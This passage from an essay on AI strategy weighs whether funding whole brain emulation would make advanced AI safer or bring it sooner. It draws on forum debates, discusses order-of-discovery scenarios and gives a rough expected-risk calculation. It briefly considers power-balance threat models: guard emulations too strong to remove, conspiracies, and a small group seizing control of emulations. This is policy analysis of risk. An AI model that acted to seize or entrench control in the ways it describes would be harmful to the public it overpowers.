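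Mass Driver raises the worry that nobody could remove a shield close to a hard limit on AI. The same worry applies to emulations even without such a limit. Suppose copies of trusted guards act as the shield and have 1 percent of the world's computing power. The public could easily overpower them, but a conspiracy with 5 percent might too. If the guards had 60 percent, they could stop any conspiracy, but nobody could remove them. A shield meant to keep the world roughly as it is would also protect any dictators already in power.

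### Whether to speed up emulation research

Some people want to fund emulation so that it arrives before advanced AI. They argue that human behavior is familiar and that the public can understand the danger of an emulated sociopath more easily than the danger of a badly designed AI. One participant in a forum debate ranked a moratorium on AI as safest, emulated humans second and superintelligent AI built by machine learning last. An opponent accepted the ranking but not the conclusion, arguing that even the kindest person might destroy everyone else by accident after being made superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years.

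*3. Uploading* proposes putting a well-aligned AI in place before emulation, so that it can enforce the law against powerful emulations. It argues that emulation without aligned AI is more dangerous than AI without emulation, because people are not reliably loyal to one another's interests.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is mainly about Salamon's worry that the money might speed up AI instead. It argues that achieving whole brain emulation would be very good but that partial progress would be bad. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex first, and AI companies would use what they learned from it to improve their systems. Researchers would probably also fill gaps in the model with machine learning, which might make it more capable without making it more human.

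Supporters sometimes assume that emulation will either fail or produce a model with roughly human motives. At the 2019 workshop, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation would not necessarily reveal much that would help AI. Wiley explains that this is because emulation may not require understanding the algorithms that neurons carry out.

A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* called emulation without understanding "totally impractical", saying that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it simulated a chip one transistor at a time. This is a good warning against copying too much detail, but it does not prove that neurons are the wrong level to copy. An emulation that models individual neurons and synapses would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which is expensive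 but not impossible. The objection about partial success is more persuasive, because researchers will almost certainly test pieces of brain before a whole one.

The commenter still favored mapping the brain's connections. He thought the cortex runs a general learning algorithm that could be dangerous in the hands of AI developers, but that small studies had already measured most of what a large map would show about it. Other regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons that produce innate drives, possibly including compassion. Scientists carefully characterize only about ten of these groups a year, and a map would help them choose which to study. The post's author doubted that anyone could reliably pick out the projects that help safety more than they help AI.

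The two sides assume different orders of discovery:

| Assumed order | What extra emulation research does |
| --- | --- |
| Whole emulation, then advanced AI | Puts human minds in place before AI |
| Useful pieces of brain, then advanced AI, then whole emulation | Brings dangerous AI closer |
| Advanced AI from other research, then whole emulation | Changes little before AI arrives |

The third order looks most likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, emulation would take about another year, because scanning and testing are physical work. It estimates that $100 million of emulation funding would make AI arrive about a day sooner, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from an appendix written mostly by an AI model. The post also predicts almost no benefit from such funding unless a global moratorium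 delays AI long enough for emulation to mature.

As a rough calculation, if a program has a 2 percent chance of producing emulations before advanced AI, and doing so would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the expected reduction in risk is 0.2 points. The program would do more harm than good on average if its partial results added more than about 0.2 points to the risk from AI when it failed to finish first.

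*Digital people could make AI safer* accepts that emulations have only a small chance of coming first, but suggests that the neuroscience might be useful earlier, through fast connections between brains and computers. These would not require a complete emulation.

Most of this dispute compares emulation with AI that nobody controls, and leaves out the danger that a small, selfish group could control the emulations. A successful emulation program would also make that danger arrive sooner. Its funders could reduce the danger by requiring, before the first copy ran, scans of many different people, independent custody of the files and legal protection for every copy.
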